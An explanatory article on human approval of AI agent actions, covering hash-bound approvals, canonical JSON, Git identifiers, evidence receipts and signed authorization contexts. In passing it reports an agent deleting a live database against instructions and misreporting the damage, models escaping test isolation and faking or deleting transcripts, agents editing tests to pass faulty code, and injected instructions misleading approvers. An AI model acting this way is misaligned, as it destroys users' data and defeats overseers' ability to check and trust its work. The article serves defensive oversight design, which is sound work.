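# Human review of AI agent outputs: binding approvals to what was reviewed, and the limits of the reviewer's judgment

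## What a human review of agent work decides

In human review of AI agent work, a person approves, changes or rejects something an AI system has made, or is about to do, before it takes effect. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a payment service. Unlike a basic chatbot, which returns one answer to one query, an agent works through many steps without direct human involvement, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A wrong step can delete files, move money or make private data public.

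Programmers have adopted agents quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using them, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Asking the user for approval before acting is a common safeguard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 let the user approve or reject individual operations while the agent runs. None of the 21 relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

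An incident in July 2025 shows what can happen without such a stop. On the ninth day of an eleven-day software project that the company SaaStr was running on the coding service Replit, the agent ran a destructive database change despite repeated instructions to leave the code alone. It erased live records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies, then wrongly reported that nobody could undo the damage. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on approval mechanisms, lists human review of the exact change before it ran among the missing safeguards. Such a review would have helped only if the reviewer recognised the danger and the change that then ran was the one they had reviewed.

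### Where the work stops for a decision

A review gate is a point where the agent's work stops until someone records a decision. Designers place gates before the agent uses a tool, before a change to shared code becomes part of the product, and before a finished result goes out.

An agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are requests to run a command, write a file, query a database or send a message. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a manual page for a toolkit for building agents, describes software that checks each call against the developer's rules. If the rules require a review, the software halts the agent and saves its state so that the reviewer can answer later. The reviewer can approve the call, edit its details, or reject it and send the agent a reason. In one of LangChain's examples, the reviewer sees the full database command, which would delete every order created before 2025,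 rather than just a notice that the agent wants to use the database.

Payments suit this kind of gate. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists them, along with deletions and messages to outsiders, as operations that need oversight. Suppose a company's agent reads incoming invoices. One morning it proposes to pay €4,800 to a printing firm, and the payment waits until the finance manager reviews it that afternoon.

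Software teams keep a project's files in a repository, which is in effect a folder that retains every earlier version. A commit is one saved set of changes to those files. A programmer or an agent makes commits on a branch, a parallel version, to avoid disturbing the version in use, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring those changes into the main version. Merging brings them in, and the review gate comes before that step. These definitions follow the glossary of GitHub, a company that hosts repositories and runs the pages where people review changes.

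GitHub's Copilot agent opens a pull request, uploads its changes and then requests a review, according to *Copilot coding agent* (GitHub, 2025). People with write access to the repository can ask for changes by mentioning the agent in a comment, and the agent then updates the same pull request.

Suppose a web shop uses an AI agent to correct the code that calculates its refunds. A customer who bought a €40 jacket at 10% off should get €36 back. The agent opens a pull request with one commit, A, that makes the code refund the right amount, and a reviewer reads A and approves it. Then a colleague comments that some labels in the code are clumsy, and the agent adds a second commit, B, to tidy them.

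Reviewing the merge does not make up for careless approval of tool calls. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code a reviewer later sees.

*ZeroGate* (2026), a report on carrying approvals forward to the moment of action, describes a simple case of a gate before delivery. A team finishes a report ahead of its release time, so it already knows the final file, the destination and the account that will send it. An approval service reviews the request with those exact details and signs a single-use pass. At release, the gate checks that the request still matches the one reviewed, that the approval is still valid and that nobody has used the pass.

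Many steps don't need human approval. In UT Austin's lecture, an agent can read a repository and run tests automatically, but a human must approve the exact action for steps such as sending an email, publishing a grade or releasing new software to users.

### What the reviewer sees and what the system keeps

The candidate is the exact output or action that the gate puts before the reviewer. For the payment, it is a transfer of €4,800 from one named account to another. For the refund change, it is the code at commit A, which GitHub displays as a diff, a view of what the change adds and removes. A goal such as "fix grades and notify everyone", an example from UT Austin's lecture, is not a candidate, because the agent works out the grades, values and recipients only while it is running. A reviewer who approves the goal therefore approves whatever the agent turns it into.

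Evidence is what the reviewer relies on besides the candidate, such as test results, logs, sources, screenshots or the invoice behind a payment. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request shows the reviewer a description of the change, its commit history, comments from colleagues and the status of any automated tests. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 63% said they compared an agent's code with the requirements, 56% said they inspected the diff, and 38% said they relied on automated tests.

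Some evidence comes from the agent itself, such as its description of what a change does, and a reviewer has reason to trust that evidence least. In the Replit case, the agent's account was wrong on the point the user most needed to know. Producing evidence can also require permission. When Copilot uploads changes, GitHub by default doesn't run the automated workflows, which often include the tests, until a person allows it. This is because the workflows can have access to secrets, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

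The approval record stores the decision, along with the approver, the candidate, any conditions and when the approval expires. UT Austin's version has five fields: a fingerprint of the action, the authenticated user who approved it, the time of approval, an expiry fifteen minutes later, and a random number that the system accepts only once, so the approval cannot be reused. If a click leaves no such record, a program has nothing to compare with the action that later arrives.

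The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, the function in UT Austin's example, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the result begins 185f8db3. The US standards agency NIST explains in its glossary entry for *message digest* that changing one bit of the data gives a completely different digest. Since there are more possible inputs than digests, some inputs must share one. The method is safe because finding two such inputs is computationally infeasible, a property that NIST calls collision resistance.

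Git, the program underneath GitHub, already identifies each commit by a 40-character hash, so commits A and B have different identifiers however small the edit between them. A payment has no such identifier, so the system has to write out the amount, payee and other details in one fixed way (a canonical form) and compute a hash from that.

A digest only shows that something changed. Correcting a comma and changing the payee both produce a new digest, and it doesn't show which edit was made or whether the original was any good.

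### The gap between checking and acting

Things can change between a decision and its execution. Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use"; a shorter name is the check-to-use gap. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that checks the state of a resource before using it, when that state can change in between and invalidate the check. In one of MITRE's examples, a program with high privileges checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link that has the same name but points to a different file, and the program writes to a file the user has no permission to change.

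A pull request is a name in this sense. GitHub keeps a reference for each one that points to the latest commit on its branch, so "the refund pull request" means commit A in the morning and commit B after the colleague's comment. Similarly, if the payment system stores only the printing firm's name and looks up the bank account when it pays, anyone who edits the supplier list before then can redirect the money. Both can happen without an attacker, when a colleague tries to help and the agent does what it is asked.

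MITRE's most basic advice is not to check before use at all, since the check gives a false sense of security. That advice doesn't work for human review, whose whole purpose is to check first. MITRE's suggestions to lock the resource before the check or to shorten the gap between check and use are more applicable, though a shorter gap only makes trouble less likely. The gap is also hard to shorten with a human reviewer, because it lasts at least as long as the person takes to answer, and often until a later merge, payment or publication.

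### Two ways for an approval to fail

Suppose commit B, in tidying the labels, also changes the calculation so that the shop refunds the list price of €40. The reviewer never saw B. If the repository treats the approval as covering the pull request, whatever it contains, the merge goes through and the shop refunds €4 too much on every such jacket. This is a failure of binding, the tie between an approval and the exact version that takes effect. The reviewer made no mistake, because A was correct.

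A reviewer's rejection can also fail to bind. LangChain lets developers set a condition that determines which tool calls pause for review, and the software evaluates that condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer requires a review, the tool runs and the reviewer's decision has no effect, even if it was a rejection.

The payment can still be wrong when the binding works. The finance manager compares the invoice with the proposed payment, sees that the amount and account match, and approves it. The system pays exactly €4,800 to that account. But the printing firm had sent the same invoice twice, and the company had already paid it the week before. This is a failure of judgment, because the manager was wrong to approve the payment.

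*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied failures of this second sort by giving 36 people a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a planted fault. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The code passed the automated checks, which the researchers had told participants covered only basic functionality. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have exposed the fault, and a test with a cancelled charge would have missed it. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, since the balance should be zero. About a quarter of the attempts at this task ended with the fault still in place. A fingerprint could not have prevented this, because it would have matched the faulty code.

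The two failures call for different remedies. A program can check whether the approved version took effect by comparing two digests, without understanding refunds. Whether the approval was right depends on what the shop owes its customers, so somebody has to know this and think to check it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. A stricter gate does not solve that problem, because it ensures that the approved version takes effect even when the approval was a mistake.

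Binding does, however, make it possible to identify errors of judgment. When the shop discovers that it has been overpaying, it will want to know whether the reviewer missed the fault or was never shown it. The shop may be unable to tell if the record contains only the word "approved". With the identifier of commit A in the record, anyone can see that the fault was added later, and the shop can fix its merge rules instead of blaming the reviewer.

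## Fingerprinting the reviewed candidate

To fingerprint the €4,800 payment, the review system takes a snapshot of it, writes the snapshot in canonical form, hashes the result and stores the digest in the approval record with the manager's decision. Any program that follows the same rules can later compute a digest from the payment about to run and compare it with the stored one.

### Taking the snapshot

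The snapshot comes first because the agent's software may still hold the same data and could change it while the manager is reading. *Approval Workflows*, the manual for ai-tool-guard, a library that pauses agents' tool calls for approval, describes making a deep copy. This copies everything in the call, including nested data, so later changes to the original don't affect the copy. The library then hashes the tool's name and its arguments (the details the agent supplied) and passes the digest to the approver with the request.

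An approver who edits the request creates a new candidate. In one of ai-tool-guard's examples, an agent asks to delete every record in a database, and the operator approves a narrower command that deletes at most 100 test records. The library computes a digest of the original request before the operator answers, then merges the edits into the call and runs it. The digest therefore identifies the full deletion, which the operator wanted to prevent. To bind the approval to the command that runs, the library would have to hash the edited call too.

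The system should also keep the snapshot itself. A 64-character digest can confirm that a file is the one the manager reviewed, but it can't be used to recover the file if it is lost.

### From payment to digest

Agents usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format made up of named fields and their values. The same payment can appear in JSON with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces. A hash function works on the exact bytes, so each version would give a different digest. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, add that without one fixed encoding it can become unclear what somebody authorised. The usual remedy is to fix the form before hashing:

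h = SHA-256(JCS(candidate))

Here "candidate" is the snapshot as a JSON object, and h is the 256-bit digest. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out the rules of JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. Many programs already follow these rules, partly because the rules come from JavaScript. The RFC is informational, not an official internet standard.

JCS removes the spaces between elements and sorts the fields of every object by name, including nested objects. It keeps lists in their original order, since a list might hold steps that an agent must carry out in sequence. It writes numbers and special characters in one fixed way and converts the text to bytes using the UTF-8 standard.

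Suppose the agent proposes this payment to the printing firm:

```
{ "to": "printer-account", "amount": "4800.00",
  "from": "main-account", "currency": "EUR" }
```

JCS turns it into a single line:

```
{"amount":"4800.00","currency":"EUR","from":"main-account","to":"printer-account"}
```

The SHA-256 digest of that line is h1. If the payment service later sends the fields in another order, JCS produces the same line, so the digest is still h1. If the amount has changed to "48000.00", the line is different and has a different digest, h2. A program that computes h2 when the approval record contains h1 can refuse the payment.

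The digest depends only on the fields the system hashes. When the printing firm sends its invoice a second time, the agent proposes a payment with the same four values, so its digest is h1 again and would match the approval from the week before. Including a payment number that the company never reuses among the hashed fields would give the two payments different digests.

Etcheverry and Ives (2026) propose an identifier for agent actions that leaves out more. Their proposal, *Action Reference*, is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The identifier is the SHA-256 digest of four fields in canonical form: the agent, the type of action, its scope and the time. They publish a worked example with a digest that begins fdd7f810, so programmers can check their own software against it. The fields don't include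 a payment's amount, so two versions of a payment could share an identifier even if one was ten times larger. The draft therefore has verifiers check the arguments separately.

### Why equal content can give unequal digests

JCS doesn't remove every difference that a person would call trivial. The remaining differences can cause false mismatches, which make the system refuse payments that the manager approved. If that happens often, somebody will be tempted to switch off the check.

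Some digest mismatches come from numbers. JCS writes 4800, 4800.00 and 4.8e3 all as 4800, so their digests match. But it stores numbers in JavaScript's binary format, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. A program that adds €0.10 and €0.20 gets 0.30000000000000004, while a program that reads the total from the invoice gets 0.3, so their digests differ.

The same format can also produce a false match, which is worse. It rounds the whole number 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992, so two account numbers that differ only in the last digit could give the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long or very precise numbers as text, and note that software would presumably not store money in this binary format anyway. That is why the amount in the example is in quotation marks. The company still has to choose one way to write each amount, since JCS treats "4800"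 and "4800.00" as different text.

Software can also alter text by interpreting it. Rundgren and colleagues show one program that reads the text "055" as a number and writes it back as "55", and another that adds ".000" to the seconds of a timestamp. Either change produces a different digest. Etcheverry and Ives avoid the timestamp problem by allowing only one format, universal time with exactly three digits after the seconds. Toraman's (2026) Internet-Draft on signed records of agent actions, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, allows several formats but forbids changing a timestamp's text before hashing it. Every program that handles the record must therefore preserve the original text.

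Accented letters have the same problem. If the printing firm is called Müller, the ü can be a single character or a plain u followed by a separate mark. The two look the same on the manager's screen but consist of different bytes. JCS leaves both forms unchanged. Toraman requires the software that creates a record to use the single-character form. A program that checks the record may reject the other form but must not quietly correct it, because it would then hash something other than what it received.

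Unknown fields are harder to handle. Suppose the payment service adds "status": "pending" when the payment arrives. This changes the digest even though the payment is the same. It is safer to agree on an exact list of fields, reject anything outside it and keep the status in a separate record. If the checker instead ignored fields it didn't recognise, the bank might act on one of them, such as an instruction to send part of the money elsewhere.

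Even an agreed list doesn't settle how to represent empty fields. Leaving out an optional field usually means the same to a person as including it with the value "null", but the two give different digests. Toraman acknowledges that the profile does not yet specify which to use for one field in its description of an action. Two organisations that compute their own digests of that description therefore can't yet rely on getting the same result.

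A field can also appear twice. If a payment has two amounts, €4,800 and €48,000, the approval screen might show the first while the payment service uses the second. Rundgren and colleagues forbid duplicate names, but many JSON parsers keep the last value without reporting an error, so the system has to check for duplicates while parsing the original text.

### The chance of an accidental match

Two different payments could in principle share a digest by accident. Among n candidates there are about n²/2 pairs. If SHA-256 spreads its results evenly over the 2²⁵⁶ possible values, the chance that a given pair matches is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Adding this up over all the pairs gives an upper bound on the chance of any match:

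P ≲ n² / 2²⁵⁷

A company reviewing a thousand candidates per second would take about 32 years to reach a trillion. For n = 10¹², the bound is 10²⁴ divided by about 2.3 × 10⁷⁷, or roughly 4 in 10⁵⁴, so a bug in the comparison code is far more likely than a collision.

The bound holds only for the full digest. The first eight characters contain 32 bits, so the divisor falls to 2³³, and the chance that any two of 10,000 candidates match is about 1 in 86. A screen can show a shortened digest, but the program should compare all 64 characters.

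The calculation also leaves out attackers. An attacker who wants two payments with the same digest would look for a weakness in the hash function rather than rely on chance, which is why collision resistance matters. Git still uses SHA-1 by default. According to Git's list of planned changes, NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, and Git 3.0 will make SHA-256 the default for new repositories. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) gives spring 2027 as Git 3.0's planned release date. GitLab already supports SHA-256 repositories, while GitHub had them in a private beta in September 2026.

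### Commit, tree and patch identifiers

For code, Git offers three identifiers that a review system could store, and they react to different changes.

A commit identifier covers the most. According to Git's description of its data model, the hash includes the complete set of files, the identifiers of the parent commits, the author and committer with their times, and the message. Git never alters a commit after creating it, so a programmer who "amends" commit A to fix a spelling mistake in its message creates a new commit with a new identifier. An approval tied to A would not match the new commit, even though the refund code is the same.

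The tree identifier covers only the files. A tree is Git's record of a folder, listing each item's name, type and identifier, and a file's identifier is computed from its contents. The top-level tree's identifier therefore changes whenever any file below it changes, but not when somebody rewords the commit message.

A tree identifier also leaves out the parent commit, which affects what the reviewer sees. Git works out a diff by comparing a commit with its parent, so two commits with identical files can show a reviewer different changes. A new refund rule might appear as an added line in one diff, while the other shows nothing about refunds because the parent already contains the rule.

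A patch identifier covers the edit rather than the finished files. Git's manual page for the patch-id command describes the identifier as a sum of the hashes of each file's diff, ignoring line numbers and, by default, whitespace. Its main purpose is to find commits that probably make the same change. It often stays the same when a programmer moves an edit onto a newer version of the project (a rebase).

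Ignoring indentation is risky in a language such as Python, where indentation determines which instructions belong together. Suppose the approved code pays a refund only if the customer has returned the jacket. If someone removes the four spaces before the line that pays the refund, that line is no longer in the "if returned" block, and every customer who asks gets the money. By default, this edit doesn't change the patch identifier. The `--verbatim` option includes the spaces, but it doesn't help when the code around the edit has changed. For example, a patch that takes 10% off "price" gives the right refund until another team redefines "price" to include the discount, and the code then subtracts it twice.

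A patch identifier can also change even though the edit stays the same. A diff normally includes a few unchanged lines around each edit to show where it belongs, and these lines go into the hash. If a colleague rewords a comment just above the refund rule, the same edit can get a new patch identifier.

| What happens after approval | Commit identifier | Tree identifier | Patch identifier (default) |
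|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rewords the commit message | changes | same | same |
| Someone changes only the indentation of new code | changes | changes | same |
| Someone moves the edit onto a newer main version | changes | usually changes | often the same |
| The refund goes from €36 to €40 | changes | changes | changes |
| A package that the code downloads gets an update | same | same | same |

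The commit identifier is the best choice for the approval record. It forces some unnecessary reviews, but rechecking a corrected commit message takes only a few seconds, while an unnoticed change to the refund rule costs money on every jacket. Tree and patch identifiers are useful for showing the reviewer how much has changed since the last approval.

The identifier helps an investigator only if the commit still exists. After an amendment, no branch leads to the old commit, and Git may eventually delete it. A company that wants to find out months later what a reviewer approved should keep the approved commits under permanent names.

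### When the candidate points to something else

The last row of the table shows a problem that no hash function can solve. If the candidate contains the name of something instead of the thing itself, the digest covers only the name.

A request to "release the refund branch" has the same digest before and after the agent adds commit B, so an approval meant for commit A would also release B. Branches are supposed to move with each new commit, as Git's documentation explains. Tags, which programmers use to mark releases, usually stay where they are, but Git doesn't guarantee it. A "latest" label on a software package moves with every new release.

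A web address works the same way. An agent might draft an email to customers with a link to a price list. The digest covers only the text of the link. If a colleague replaces the price list that evening, the email still matches its approval in the morning, and the customers see prices that the reviewer never saw.

The remedy is to look up the name first and hash what it refers to. The request to release a branch becomes a request to release commit A, and "latest" becomes a version number with the digest of that version's files. As in the example, the payment names the printing firm's account instead of the firm. Git does the same when a project includes another repository, storing the identifier of a particular commit from that repository in the project's tree.

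Storing a digest of the price list file would reveal a replacement made before the email goes out, but the file could still be replaced between then and when customers open the link. Attaching the file to the email instead of linking to it avoids this problem.

Some values aren't known during review. If the printing firm charges in dollars, the cost in euros depends on the exchange rate when the bank makes the payment. The candidate can then include a limit for the manager to approve, such as "no more than €4,800".

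### What equal digests do not prove

Toraman (2026), in *The NOA Action Digest*, proposes a digest for linking a human approval to later records of the same action, such as an entry in a payment system. Like the receipt profile, it is an individual draft, a proposal from one author that the IETF has not adopted. It applies the JCS formula to exactly ten text fields. They include the digest of the approval record, a digest of the action's details and a random number for that one attempt. The software hashes them, puts a fixed label in front of the result and hashes again:

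d = SHA-256(label ‖ SHA-256(JCS(fields)))

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces. The label prevents anyone from passing the digest off as one made for another purpose. The random number gives two attempts at the same payment different digests and keeps the details private. Without it, an outsider who saw the digest and knew everything except the amount could try every sum up to €10,000. A computer can hash those million guesses in seconds.

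Toraman sums up the limits of such a digest as "Correlation is not attestation." Two records with the same digest describe the same action in the same terms, but they don't show that the action took place. The payment service could crash just after the comparison, or the bank could reject the transfer. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández likewise separate the request that somebody authorised from what the software then executes, and regard the link between the two as an open problem.

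A match doesn't show that the approval was genuine either, because anyone can invent an approval record and compute its digest. Toraman reports that a completely forged set of documents passed the digest calculation in the software that accompanies the draft. The software rejected the forgery only when it checked the signature on the approval record. Even a valid signature doesn't prove which person clicked "approve", because the signature comes from the review system.

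If two systems build their digests by different rules, a mismatch could mean that the payments differ or only that the rules do, so Toraman recommends reporting the result as indeterminate. The receipt profile describes a test run in July 2026 in which a reconciliation program reported an indeterminate result for a record that should have matched, because the program had no reference example for the other party's method.

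A digest also does not show what the approver understood. Toraman lists "the deceived approver" as a remaining weakness because the method does not prove that the person saw an accurate description of the action. If a fault in the approval screen had shown the finance manager €480 while the system hashed a payment of €4,800, the digests would still match when the money was sent.

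## Recording the evidence and the display behind a decision

The reviewer of the refund change approves commit A partly because the test report next to it shows no failures. The finance manager approves the €4,800 payment because the invoice matches, company policy lets one manager sign for that amount, and the screen shows the right figure. The candidate's digest covers none of this. If the tests ran on an earlier version of the code, or the screen left off a zero, the approval record would look the same. The record also has to identify the evidence, the policy and the display so that someone can check for such errors later.

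### Tying a test result to the code it tested

Suppose the agent's first attempt at the refund code passes all its tests. The agent then rewrites the rounding rule, saves the result as commit A and attaches the test report it already has. The report is genuine but describes the earlier code. A digest of the report would only show that nobody has edited it since the digest was computed.

The remedy is to put the candidate's identifier inside the evidence before hashing it:

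e = SHA-256(JCS(evidence record))

The evidence record contains the identifier of the tested commit, the command that ran, its result and a digest of the full log. When a reviewer opens commit A, the system counts only the records that contain A's identifier. The approval record stores e, so an investigator can find the exact report behind the decision.

An invoice exists before the payment, so it can't include a reference to the payment. The approval record has to link the two by storing a digest of the invoice file alongside the payment's digest. If the printing firm sends the identical file again, a program can find its digest in last week's approval record and warn the manager. A newly exported copy of the same invoice would probably have different bytes, so the program would miss it.

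Bridge's *Exact Candidate Verification* describes a tool that binds evidence to code in this way. Its developers added the feature in July 2026, according to Bridge's list of changes. The tool first looks up the exact tree under review, T0, and the nearest earlier tree that somebody explicitly approved, F (the "frontier"). It then returns a command for each missing piece of evidence, with both identifiers filled in:

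```
bb bridge run-evidence --id unit --tree <T0> --frontier <F>
```

The command creates a temporary folder containing only the files that Git tracks in T0 and runs the project's unit tests there, so a helper file that exists only on the programmer's laptop can't make the tests pass. Bridge writes the logs and a receipt outside the temporary folder.

The receipt contains both tree identifiers. F supplies the starting point, which a tree identifier leaves out, and everything that differs between F and T0 still needs approval. The receipt also contains digests of the project's settings, its evidence policy and the test command. Without the test command's digest, someone could replace the command with one that does nothing and reports success.

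Another entry confirms that the command didn't modify any tracked files. Without this check, a test script could correct the refund calculation, test the corrected code and produce a passing result for code that nobody will merge. The receipt also has a fingerprint of the part of the project the evidence concerns.

A receipt counts only for the candidate it names. Changing a file's contents or executable permission invalidates the receipt, but changing the file's timestamp doesn't. When a person approves the candidate, Bridge adds the digests of the successful receipts to the approval record.

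An agent could also try to change what counts as enough evidence. If its pull request removed the refund test from the list of required tests, a tool that read the list from the pull request would find nothing missing. Bridge reads the rules from F, reports any change to them as a failure and does not run the evidence. Somebody has to approve the new rules separately before they can be used to judge later code.

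That protection covers the list of tests but not necessarily the tests themselves, which are usually ordinary files in T0. If the agent edits the refund test to expect €40 instead of €36, the faulty code passes and gets a valid receipt. The diff shows the edit, but the reviewer has to notice it. Bridge also lets test preparation use external caches, so a package from outside the repository may differ between two runs on the same tree.

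### When the agent can alter the evidence

Agents sometimes tamper with records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recounts an incident in which OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts, and reported a few successful demonstrations of faking the record of a tool call.

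In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme proposes storing digests of selected messages, approvals and tool calls in a system outside the agents' reach, such as a blockchain. If someone later edits one of these records, its digest will no longer match the stored one. But this only protects what the system captured. An agent that controls the logging software can replace the real message with a harmless one before it is hashed, and the stored digest will match the substitute. This is a position paper and does not test the design.

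For the refund change, this means the company should run the tests on a machine the agent can't control. Hashing a report the agent wrote protects it from later edits, but the report could have been false from the start.

### What the approver signs

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a way to cover the action, the policy and the display with one signature. It is an individual Internet-Draft from one company, EMILIA Protocol, and not a standard. Revision 12, dated 16 August 2026, lists "Standards Track" as the status its author intends, but the IETF's page for the draft lists no group that has adopted it.

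There has also been little independent testing. Schrock's three reference programs for checking receipts all come from the same repository. An outside developer's program passed 164 test cases in July 2026, but more cases have been added since.

The central part is the Authorization Context, a short record that the system creates for each approver. For the printing firm's payment it might look like this, with some fields left out and the digests shortened to a1, p1 and s1:

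```
{ "action_hash": "a1",
  "policy_id": "payments-under-5000@v3",
  "policy_hash": "p1",
  "display_hash": "s1",
  "audience": "https://payments.company.example",
  "approver": "finance-manager",
  "required_approvals": 1,
  "nonce": "7Qm2...",
  "issued_at": "2026-09-07T14:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-09-07T14:15:00Z" }
```

The software puts the context in canonical form and hashes it, and the manager signs the result:

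c = SHA-256(JCS(context))

signature = Sign(manager's private key, c)

Since c depends on every field, changing any of them afterwards invalidates the signature. Schrock recommends keeping the private key on the manager's own phone or security key, which requires a fingerprint or PIN before signing. The company that runs the approval system then doesn't have the key, so it can't forge the signature. An approver who refuses also signs the refusal.

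The **action hash** identifies the payment. Without it, somebody could attach the manager's signed approval to a payment of €48,000. Besides the four payment fields used earlier, Schrock also hashes other details, including which agent proposed the action and when. A request next week for the same €4,800 therefore has a different digest.

The **policy hash** identifies the exact rules in force. The policy's name isn't enough, because someone can edit a policy without renaming it. Suppose the company starts requiring managers to check the register of paid invoices. Without the hash, an earlier approval would appear to satisfy the new rule. Schrock forbids this even when the two policies have the same name and version.

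The **display hash** identifies what the signing software prepared for the screen. If the manager later insists that the screen showed €480, the company can't check that claim against a record without this field. The field is optional, but a company can require it for payments it chooses.

The **audience** is the address of the service that should act on the approval. Many companies run a test copy of their payment system with the same settings as the live one. Without an audience, someone could present the live system with an approval that the manager gave while trying out the test copy. The service must compare the audience with an address in its own configuration, because whoever presents the approval could also supply a matching address. Revision 10 mentioned an audience in its abstract but left the field out of its example, and Schrock added the field in revision 11.

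The **nonce** is a random number of at least 128 bits, different for every approver and every request. Without it, one signature would be valid for two otherwise identical requests. The payment service still has to record which approvals it has already used.

The **expiry** limits how long the approval lasts, fifteen minutes in the draft's example. Without it, an approval would remain usable even after the facts behind it changed. For example, the manager might approve the payment in September, and the system might send it in November, after the company had settled the invoice some other way.

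Recording the **number of approvers** required prevents a partial approval from passing as a complete one. In Schrock's example, a $2.4 million transfer needs two approvers. Each signs a separate context that includes the total required and that person's position in the list. The service must refuse the transfer if it has only one signature, if both signatures come from the same approver, or if the party that proposed the transfer is among the approvers.

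All contexts for one attempt also share a second random number. Without it, someone could combine the treasurer's signature from an attempt that the company abandoned on Monday with the director's signature from a new attempt on Tuesday. These checks compare enrolled identities and, as Schrock acknowledges, they don't stop two approvers from colluding or one person from controlling two identities.

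### Building the display from the candidate

A person can't tell from a digest whether a payment is for €480 or €4,800, so the approver relies on the words and figures on the screen. The easiest way to produce this text is to ask the agent for a summary. The agent might write "Pay the printing firm's September invoice, €4,800" while its tool call sends the money to another account, either by mistake or because someone planted an instruction in a document it read. If the approver accepted the summary, the system would execute the tool call and send the money to the wrong account.

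Schrock calls this mismatch the gravest risk in the protocol. The signing software must therefore build the display from the same data it hashes, never from a separate description. For high-value payments, the company must also register the display template as part of the policy, so that the policy hash covers it. Above a threshold the company sets, the amount and payee must also appear on a second screen the operator of the approval system doesn't control. For example, the bank could send them to the manager's phone.

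A payment service can also check the display before paying. In one method Schrock describes, the service rebuilds the display text from the payment by fixed rules, hashes it and compares the result with the display hash that the manager signed. It also verifies a signature from the manager's signing software, using a key it already trusts. If the signed text contained €480 and the payment is for €4,800, the hashes differ and the service refuses to pay. It also refuses if the company requires this proof and none arrives.

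Even this doesn't show what appeared on the screen, because malware on the phone could display one amount while the signing software records another. Through revision 9, the draft claimed that a receipt proved the display was faithful. Schrock dropped the claim in revision 10, after Arun Thallapelly, who wrote a related draft, pointed out that nobody could verify it later unless the evidence included the displayed text.

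### Approval cards and the agent's explanation

Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, part of the manual for software that sends agents' requests to people in chat programs, describes a simpler design that hashes the whole request message. Each card contains the action, the agent's stated intent, an estimate of the damage the action could do, instructions for undoing it and an expiry time. If the software detects an action that is hard to reverse, such as a command that deletes database records, it adds a warning to the card that the action is irreversible.

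The software hashes all these fields together and displays them word for word. The operator's answer must include the resulting digest, which the manual calls the card hash. If anyone removes the warning after the request but before the answer, the digest no longer matches any card the software issued, so the software rejects the approval. It also rejects late answers, even if the chat program still shows a working "approve" button. Months later, an investigator can check the card's text as well as the decision.

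According to the manual's list of fields, however, the card shows the action as the tool's name and a digest of its arguments. For a payment, the operator would see something like "send_payment" followed by a 64-character digest. The agent's stated intent might then be the only readable account of the amount. The card hash would preserve that account even if it was wrong, so a payment card should show the amount and payee in full, taken from the arguments.

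The two designs also differ in who can check the record. Bernstein protects its log with an HMAC, a digest that depends on a secret key. Anyone who can verify such a digest can also create one, so an outside auditor has to trust whoever holds the key. Schrock rules out shared keys for receipts that outsiders need to verify. With a signature, the auditor needs only the approver's public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them.

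The agent's explanation is still worth showing, because the payment data doesn't contain the reason for the payment or for involving a person. Schrock lets the agent choose one of six reasons for asking a person, such as a large amount, an irreversible action or uncertainty about its own assessment, and add a note of up to 280 characters.

The signing software must display the note as plain text without links, label it as the agent's unverified claim and keep it visibly separate from the payment details. An attacker who has misled the agent can use the note to mislead the manager too, for example by having it say "urgent, already agreed by phone". All approvers of the same action must receive the same note, or a dishonest system could give each one a different explanation. The company's policy software must not relax any requirement based on the note's contents, since an agent could then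 avoid review by choosing the right words.

The note becomes part of the signed context, which preserves the reason the agent gave the approver but doesn't make it true. Such records can last for years, and the notes may contain customer details or internal findings. Schrock therefore advises companies to record a policy rule's identifier when the rule covers the reason.

### Earlier rules in payment and signature law

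European payment law already requires much of this for amounts and payees. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls it dynamic linking. When a customer confirms an online payment, the bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The confirmation produces an authentication code specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen from alteration, and under Article 4 it may accept each code only once. The European Commission cites the higher risk of fraud in remote payments as its reason.

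The European Banking Authority has confirmed that Article 5 of the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical solution and that the code doesn't have to come from the payer's own device.

Dynamic linking covers less than an Authorization Context. It requires no record of the invoice or the company's internal policy. For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees. Moving €1,000 between payees in the same batch would change neither, although the bank has a separate duty to protect the amounts. Article 17 also lets banks skip these checks for some dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that those systems are as secure. The printing firm's payment might therefore not need an authentication code.

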